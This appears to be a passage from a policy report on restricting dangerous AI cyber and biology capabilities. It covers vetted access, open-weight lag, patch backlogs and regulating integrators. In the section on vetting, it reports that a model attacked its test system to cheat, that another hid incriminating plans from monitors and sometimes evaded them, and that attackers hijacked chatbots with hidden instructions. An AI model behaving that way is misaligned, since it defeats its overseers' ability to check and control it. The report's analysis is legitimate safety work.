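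These layers make misuse rarer and harder but don't rule it out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that probably no developer can yet build a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. The company aims to make any bypass narrow or difficult to find. It also aims to notice quickly when one works, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it do so.

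Most of this depends on the developer's control of the computer that runs the model:

| Control | How it works | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Users can often remove them |
| Classifiers and monitoring | The developer's software checks requests and answers | Private copies run without them |
| Bans and vetted access | The developer decides who may use the model, and with which safeguards | Anyone can download a copy |
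| Withheld weights | Outsiders can reach the model only through the developer | The control ends for good |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Refusals are the only item in the table that comes with a model's weights, and in practice they have offered little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the safeguards of two leading Chinese open-weight models hardly hindered testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that one of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI.

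Controls can include withdrawing a model after its release, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had just released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the order.

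Whether or not the order was justified, it almost immediately removed a model with hundreds of millions of users. No government could do that to an open-weight model after its release, so the developer has to act beforehand. In August, Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a two-week delay, which Z.ai planned to spend testing and strengthening its controls.

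The June order also shows a drawback of hosting for legitimate users, who lost the model overnight because of a dispute between its developer and a government. A hospital or bank that had built its defences on the model would have lost those defences too.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the longest-running test of vetted access to a dangerous model. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It instead gave access to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), members would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free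 use.

The aim was to give defenders a head start before similar models reached people who would misuse them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

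Since June, Anthropic has restricted who can use its strongest model without the public safeguards, rather than who can use the model at all. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are again one underlying model. Anyone can pay for Fable, which blocks or limits work in risky areas, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. This spreads the model's ordinary benefits widely, but it makes the safeguards on the public version matter much more, because someone who gets past them reaches the same underlying model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview altogether, an outsider who got past the safeguards on another product gained only a weaker model.

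In August the company added a third form of access, in which customers receive the model's results but never instruct it. A firm can have Mythos scan the firm's code and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. The new form of access is a good example of what Anderljung and Hazell call targetedness, because it keeps much of the defensive value and customers lose little except the freedom to ask the model for something else.

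On October 6, Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with three levels of vetted access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checks on reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
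| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, but the tiers differ in how many safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Individuals must show government identification. Red-team applicants must confirm that they run background checks on staff, and must provide evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. The US government helps review every new applicant for the top tier, and existing Glasswing members move into it. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in all tiers.

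Much of this resembles the customer checks that DNA suppliers make, and it has a similar weakness, since a trusted customer may have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. The terms therefore also cover passwords, devices and how often customers must replace their access keys. Unlike a DNA supplier, which can't see what happens after delivery, an AI developer such as Anthropic can keep watching how a customer uses the model and cut off access.

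The checks also exclude some people with honest purposes. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the laws of the country where it operates, or because a government there could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each rule is reasonable, but together they favour defenders in countries that the company and the US government trust. Attackers can target networks anywhere, so the least protected networks may be those whose owners can't get the best tools.

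### GPT-6 Astra and "the right tools and access"

OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. Under its policy, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

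Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced much less text. Specialists then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

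In OpenAI's summary, Astra can do this "with the right tools and access", so the rating already assumes a competent integrator. OpenAI got its published test results from a version with reduced refusals, which ordinary customers don't have. Booz Allen used its Cyber Weapon Index to argue that the unit of risk is the system, not the model, and OpenAI's definition is compatible with that. Even so, a control doesn't necessarily have to cover the whole system. If an attack needs both a model and a harness, withholding the model stops it, even if the harness is easy to copy.

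OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, then made the model public on September 3 with its safeguards on. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with access to its full hacking ability included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. It also reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore earns money from approving people as trustworthy, which is a reason to want outsiders to check how it decides.

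By the end of November, OpenAI had widened access through a two-tier programme called Daybreak. Approved members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for them. Only approved organisations can join the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. They need approval beyond Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key and to pass an identity check. Customers may not share their access with clients or outside users.

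Vetting addresses misuse, but a model can also do harm that its user never asked for. Even a trusted customer with a careful security team is exposed to this, so OpenAI needs monitoring as well as vetting. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's use of tools and can stop a task, but its *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

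The safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at first than it wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company accepts that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. The length of the delay therefore matters, because a control that blocks useful work is easier to justify if those who still have access use the time well.

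### How far behind open-weight models are

A control on a hosted model lasts, at most, until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Testers estimate that interval by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model that did about as well and counting the months between their releases.

AISI did this in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while eight usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on its simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. So GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models that AISI had tested privately in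 2025.

AISI has more confidence in the shorter figure because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks. When a model gets stuck on a network, testers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long task going, and a better harness might fix the second problem. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which is another reason to think the real lag was slightly shorter than the measured one.

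The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same result for cyber ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure from a different measure, the cybersecurity version of the research group's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many results into one score for each model. On October 16, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this version, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

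AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and different models, so their results don't establish that the lag grew between July and October. Evaluators also disagree on whether the lag is longer in cyber than in general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026, shorter than its figure for cyber, whereas CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability (six months) than in cyber (four). The evidence supports a range of about four to seven months, but not a much more precise estimate.

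If that range holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, between early August and early November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and a lag measured on earlier models can't show whether open-weight developers will match those jumps as quickly.

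The prediction may have slightly overestimated how fast open models would advance. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of the best closed models in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. In Booz Allen's October scores, the best Chinese model also still trailed Mythos at breaking into a network. The gap was closing, but GLM-5.3 doesn't seem to have matched April's Mythos Preview.

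Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote in June that the restrictions no longer mattered much. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren is right that no restriction can last, but he dismissed these ones too early. The open models of June matched a model from February, and results on AISI's networks suggest that models improved a lot between February and April. A delay of several months is still valuable if defenders use it.

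The window could also close sooner for reasons other than open weights. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might offer them without adequate safeguards. Thieves could also steal the weights. Once an open-weight equal appears, it will probably be cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt on its company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

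### Why repair became the slow step

Companies that restrict their models want defenders to use the delay to fix weaknesses before attackers can find them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the company's aim as getting the technology to trusted defenders before attackers can use it at scale. The best public record of progress is Anthropic's count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures for May come from Anthropic's first progress report and from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which quoted the count at the time. Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures on November 2.

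| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected by those reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A patch is a software change that removes a flaw. In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even if nobody found another flaw.

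The real situation is probably somewhat better, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and not every real flaw is worth fixing. But the backlog grew during the extra months the restriction was meant to provide, and the November count came just as the predicted window for Mythos Preview was ending.

Repair is slow because nearly every step still needs people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Outside security firms do most of this for Anthropic, which says this human review limits the pace. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 6,009 of them (94%) real, though some were duplicates. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without an outside check, sometimes at their request.

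The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to design a fix. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. They were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

In May, Anthropic also offered a more hopeful explanation. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of the reports were recent, so the company expected many more patches soon. For the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, the 90 days had run out by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures had gone to those flaws, which is very unlikely, about 60% of them would still lack one. Anthropic has since removed duplicate and withdrawn reports from its totals, so the true share could be lower, but the early date of the May count explains only a small part of the shortfall.

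Repair goes much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, and paid staff can act on a finding without waiting for a stranger to read a report. The bottleneck is therefore largely organisational, and giving more people a stronger model would lengthen open-source projects' queue of unpatched flaws before shortening it. Anthropic has shifted some of its support towards repair, with $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate parts of the work.

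Outsiders have also questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's September summary, which counted 421 patched flaws, with its public list of individual findings, which showed only 202. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. His result on severity fits Anthropic's May report, in which reviewers confirmed 62% of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company released too little detail for anyone to judge its claims.

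If Claude exaggerates how serious many flaws are, the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Maintainers may be right to leave minor problems for later, and the number of serious flaws patched would be a better measure of progress than the total number patched.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched if a fix has been released since it was reported. Users still have to install the fix, and attackers can learn from it where the weakness was. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the update reached users. Faster updates are therefore as important as more patches. Organisations can also use the time for measures that work whatever flaws remain, such as stronger logins, safer default settings and complete activity logs, all of which Anthropic recommends.

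### The same delay in biology and drones

Delay is most useful where defenders can use the time to build lasting protection. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the restricted model to fix flaws that attackers would have exploited, and those fixes remain in place after the weights of an equally capable model become public.

Controls on models can do almost nothing about drones, because the small image-recognition programs that guide drones are already public and no developer can withhold them. A drone maker who wants help writing code can get it from weaker open-weight models.

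In biology, a stronger model could help people who lack sound advice. Bad advice from the models of 2025 held back some of Active Site's beginners, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. Restricting access to the best models could leave some would-be attackers with worse advice for a while. It would make no difference to people who have a workable plan but fail at the lab work, and it wouldn't affect specialised design programs that are already free to download.

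Anthropic restricts its strongest model in biology as well as in hacking, and life science researchers apply for access through a separate vetting programme. How long these restrictions will remain effective is less certain. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, but AISI warns that its own estimate applies only to cyber ability.

In biology, the time gained by controls on models would have to go into defences such as vaccines, hospital preparedness and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, because the human body can't be patched the way Mozilla patches a browser. These defences take longer than a few months to put in place. If open-weight models trail the best models by seven months in biology too, one that matches the best model of December 2026 would be available by July 2027, three months before the new US rules on DNA orders are fully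 in force.

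## What can be asked of the people and firms that integrate models?

Governments can require firms that build products on AI models to check their customers, keep records, limit what their software can do and pay for harm they should have prevented. Such duties have little effect on someone who connects a model to tools alone at home, and none on a hostile state. But attackers often buy parts or services from lawful firms, so rules for those firms can affect attackers who would ignore the rules. So far the law places few duties on integrators in biology and hacking. The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on AI, places most of its duties about these dangers on model developers.

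### Who the integrators are

LawAI sorts the actors a law could target into seven roles: chip makers, cloud computing firms, data suppliers, model developers, firms that deploy applications, platforms such as online marketplaces, and end users. Integrators are mostly deployers and end users. Before choosing a target, LawAI would have lawmakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the powers and staff to enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. The answers differ greatly between kinds of integrator:

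| Integrator | Example | What can reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with customers | A cloud laboratory, or a company that tests clients' networks | Licences, audits, lawsuits | Firms in countries without such rules |
| Maker of general agent software | Anthropic, with Claude Code | The same, and it can close accounts | It serves too many users to know each one's purpose |
| Open-source project | Volunteers who publish a harness | Rules for sites that host the code | Nobody can recall the copies |
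| Lone user | Someone running an open-weight model at home | Criminal law, usually after the harm | Hard to find in advance |
| Hostile state | Russia's drone programme | Sanctions and treaties | It can ignore both |

The same person can be easy or hard to reach depending on which tools they use. A criminal who uses Claude Code with a hosted Claude model has an account that Anthropic can close. If he switches to a downloaded harness and an open-weight model, no supplier is watching him.

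In cybersecurity, most of the integrators a regulator would find are defenders. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* reports that the security firms Tenable and Proofpoint have built their own harnesses, as have most large companies. Another firm, Cato Networks, connected OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to its own harness and had it attack a simulated company network. The system completed whole attacks in six scenarios, in as little as 40 minutes, though Cato had given it a stolen low-level login. An agency could not license every company that does this work. LawAI points out that when an industry is fragmented, indirect tools such as liability may be more practical than direct regulation. If newcomers can enter easily, rules that bind only established firms may push the work towards less scrupulous ones.

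### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) makes the best-known argument for moving attention away from models. Its example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The message may be an ordinary email about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Better model safeguards would not help, because the user doesn't have to get past any.

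They make the same argument about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are general questions about laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They conclude that defences belong mainly at the point where attackers use the output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also think an account's history is much easier to judge in retrospect than a single request, because it may contain hundreds of queries and investigators may be able to match them to a real attack. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This duty would fall on many integrators and cloud firms, but not on people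 who run models on their own machines.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with an essay, "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He agrees with many of their points but argues that acting on the model sometimes makes sense, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many there are. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two approaches "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do in general, and "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a specific setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather.

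An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls many criticisms of model-centred governance compelling, but aims to organise the dispute rather than settle it. Its main objection is that making one component less hazardous may not reduce harm. For example, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system after Hurricane Katrina because a levee had broken, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends that policymakers start from the harm and map everything that contributes to it, including people and organisations, before choosing where to act. Under its proposal, firms that deploy AI would assess the risks of their own uses and leave systemic risks to others. Its worked example is image-based sexual abuse, so it does not show how well the method suits weapons.

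The evidence from biology mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Active Site's beginners were no more likely to finish the core tasks when they used models, even without safety classifiers, and a DNA supplier knows much more than a chatbot about what a customer intends to make. But newer models give better advice, so O'Keefe's case for acting on the model is stronger now than it was in 2024. A map of the kind the Knight essay recommends would include the model, the supplier and the hospitals that would treat the victims.

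For drones, Narayanan and Kapoor are almost entirely right about the model. The same image recognition method can count animals or find vehicles, and the network can't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Their remedy, which is to put defenses where the output is used, is harder to apply in a war because that place is the battlefield. Defenders there need jammers and interceptors, and there is no firm to regulate. A map of the bottlenecks would also show Russia's drone schools, which a list of technical components would miss, although outsiders can't close them.

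Cyberattacks are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI's newest models took over a test network that an older model never could, so it matters a great deal who can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding is also harder to maintain now that Anthropic's models have found tens of thousands of possible flaws. An AI agent sees more context than a chatbot because it can read the files and names on the network it is attacking, but a user can still lie to it about having permission.

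Two of their recommendations have held up better. They wanted tests of models to give defenders early warning, which is close to the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They also wanted defences outside the model, which are needed because software is slow to be repaired. Tracing the harm from slow repairs would lead a policymaker to the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who need time and money more than a safer model.

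### What the EU's AI Act asks of integrators

EU law distinguishes models from systems in the same way engineers do. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model is not an AI system by itself, but becomes part of one when someone adds components such as a user interface. The AI Act puts different duties on the model's developer and on whoever offers the system.

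An amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates as entering into force on July 27, 2026, postponed many of the duties on systems. Together with guidance for model developers, it leaves this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most rules on telling users about AI |
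| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers must bring models released before August 2025 into line |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

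Developers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that developers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers must also tell firms that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. The Commission has opened a channel for those firms to report developers that break the rules.

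An integrator takes on a developer's duties only in unusual cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the level above which the Act presumes a model to be among the most capable, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, or 33 times the amount that normally marks a model as general-purpose. Training the refusals out of an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold therefore exempts the many firms that adapt a model for ordinary work, but also one of the modifications most likely to make a model dangerous.

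Duties on high-risk systems are heavier. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an integrator becomes the responsible provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers normally need a written agreement with the provider, but suppliers of free, open-source tools don't, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

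These duties would barely apply to an integrator who helped with a weapon or an intrusion. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the eight listed areas of high-risk use as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers AI that keeps a power grid safe, but not an AI agent built to break into one or software that runs a cloud laboratory. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only automates a task does not qualify, even inside a regulated product.

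Other exclusions remove most of the integrators that cause concern. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, notes that the Act leaves out AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation runs it. The Act's 2024 text, as given in DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*, also excludes purely personal, non-professional use. A lone attacker would break criminal law anyway, so this exclusion matters mainly because nobody has to build record-keeping and safeguards into his tools.

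The European Union ban that took effect on December 2 is a better guide to what a duty on integrators could look like. Nobody may put a system on the market if it is intended to make the forbidden images, or if it foreseeably and repeatably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards have to cover foreseeable attempts to get around them, and what the rule requires depends partly on how much control the provider keeps. A firm that runs its system through a website may have to follow up misuse, while the fixes expected after an open-source release depend on what is reasonable for that kind of release. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make such images.

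A similar rule for hacking agents would be harder to write because the same commands can be a crime or a paid security test, depending on whether the network's owner agreed. Intimate images raise the same problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor removed them from their list of exceptions after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. The EU addresses this by requiring systems intended for such images to include a way of collecting and proving consent. The equivalent for a hacking agent would be proof that the network's owner had approved the test.

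### When the seller must ask what a product is for

Export law has long made sellers consider who the buyer is and what the product is for. The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence even for ordinary goods if the seller knows the goods will help make chemical or biological weapons or certain drones. A seller who is aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. The US government also publishes a list of foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply, even with goods others can buy freely. Under the EU's rules, a seller who knows that a product not on the EU's control list is meant for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.

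These rules are useful because they work without a list of every dangerous combination of goods. A pump or a small computer can be harmless in one shipment and need a licence in the next. The burden falls on sellers, who must investigate suspicious orders, and on honest buyers in countries that sellers regard as risky. Sellers may refuse some good customers because they lose only one sale by doing so, but could be prosecuted for a mistaken approval.

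The duty is limited by what a seller can find out, which for standard electronics is very little. Someone who buys from a local shop doesn't export anything. Software that anyone can download for free is generally outside the US rules, so those rules do little about open-source harnesses. End-use rules work best for specialised equipment and services, whose buyers usually have to explain what they need.

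### Checks, logs, limits and damages

Lawmakers can influence integrators in four main ways. The most familiar is customer checks, which cloud laboratories, DNA suppliers and model developers with vetted access already use. LawAI describes proposals to extend them to online marketplaces, which would verify buyers of some chemicals and laboratory equipment and report suspicious patterns, as banks do. Sites where people hire others for small jobs could check who orders certain tasks and let workers refuse suspicious ones without penalty, since an attacker who lacks laboratory skills may try to hire someone who has them. The firms pay for the checks, and honest customers with unusual requests or no institution behind them wait longest. An attacker can get through by using someone else's respectable identity or buying from a supplier that doesn't check.

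The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom LawAI cites, has proposed that AI agents carry credentials resembling licence plates. Marketplaces could then check agents' purchases more closely. Dishonest users would remove the plates, so marketplaces would have to treat any agent without one as suspicious. That would mean suspecting nearly every agent until most honest ones carried plates.

Organisations can be asked to log the instructions their systems receive and what the systems do. Logs rarely stop an attack, but they let investigators work out how one happened and make it harder for a firm to deny that it ignored warnings. They also help with reviewing an account's past activity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider easier than judging single requests. Storage is cheap, so the main drawback is the risk to privacy. A security firm's logs may describe every client's weaknesses, which makes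 the logs worth stealing. Logging is also less useful against a lone user, who can delete his own logs.

Limits on what an agent may do belong in the harness. A network-testing service could confine its agent to computers a client has shown it controls, and a laboratory could have a person approve any experiment that uses new genetic material. Such limits take developers time and make the product slower and less flexible for customers. LawAI notes that people who have to approve an AI system's actions may just rubber-stamp them, so a limit that requires approval a few times a week is probably more useful than one that requires it every minute. Limits protect well against accidents and against outsiders who take over an honest firm's agent, but not against a person who controls the harness and wants to cause harm, because he can remove them.

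Liability means that an integrator pays damages for harm it should have prevented. LawAI would put the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, a principle from the law of damages. Deployers would be responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that no deployer could reasonably have expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests a stricter standard by comparing integrators to car makers, who have to plan for "ordinary abuse" by drivers, even abuse that the contract forbids. By that standard, a ban in the terms of service would not excuse an integrator who did nothing about foreseeable misuse.

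California's law AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously. EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective program will not have to prove that its maker was careless. It excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

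Liability works poorly for the largest harms, since a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is at most $2,000 a year, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more than that on safety. LawAI mentions compulsory insurance as a remedy. If the start-up had to carry $100 million of cover, a fair premium would be at least $100,000 a year, and the insurer would have a reason to demand safeguards. Small firms would find this expensive, and some would leave the market. Volunteers who publish a harness would have no income to pay for the insurance.

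LawAI also warns that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty. An agency with enough staff to inspect firms regularly may therefore achieve more than one with high fines and no inspectors. The European Commission likewise expects enforcement to depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources. The Commission's AI Office enforces the bans and transparency rules when the same company makes both the model and the system, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. National authorities oversee most independent integrators, so scrutiny may vary by country.

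### Do hostile integrators escape?

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital will not keep logs because a regulator told him to, so rules that rely on attackers' cooperation will fail. Rules for the firms that attackers buy from or target avoid this problem. Attackers also use honest firms' own AI systems against them. LawAI describes cases in which attackers planted hidden instructions that a chatbot then read, which let them take over a user's session. Limiting what a firm's AI can access reduces the damage from such an attack, even if the attacker ignores the law.

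Nobody has counted how many hostile integrators depend on lawful suppliers. The available evidence suggests that many do, but much of it comes from sources that could only detect dependent ones. All 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity used a hosted model, because Anthropic could not see anyone else. The most informative case among them is the espionage group that had the skill to build its own harness but still depended on Claude, which Anthropic could withdraw. RAND's AI agents also relied on a commercial harness and hosted models.

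As with any chokepoint, the supplier must also recognise the dangerous customer, and the customer must lack an alternative. The share of attackers that a rule on suppliers stops is therefore roughly

stopped = d × r × (1 − s)

where d is the share who depend on a lawful supplier, r is the share of those whom suppliers recognise and refuse, and s is the share of those refused who find another way. The values below are invented, but they reflect the differences described in earlier examples. For a project that needs new DNA, d might be 0.9, r 0.8 and s 0.5, and the rule would stop 36%. For drone electronics, d might be 0.95, because almost everyone buys processors, but with r at 0.05 and s at 0.9 the rule would stop only about 0.5%. For hacking with the strongest models, d might be 0.8, r 0.5 and s 0.4, which gives 24%.

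In hacking, d will fall as open-weight models catch up, perhaps within months. If it fell to 0.3, the rule would stop only 9%, even if suppliers became no worse at recognising attackers. A harness maker can't compensate by checking its customers more carefully, because attackers could also download a free harness. In biology, dependence comes from physical materials, so it will fall only as more laboratories make their own DNA, not as open-weight models improve.
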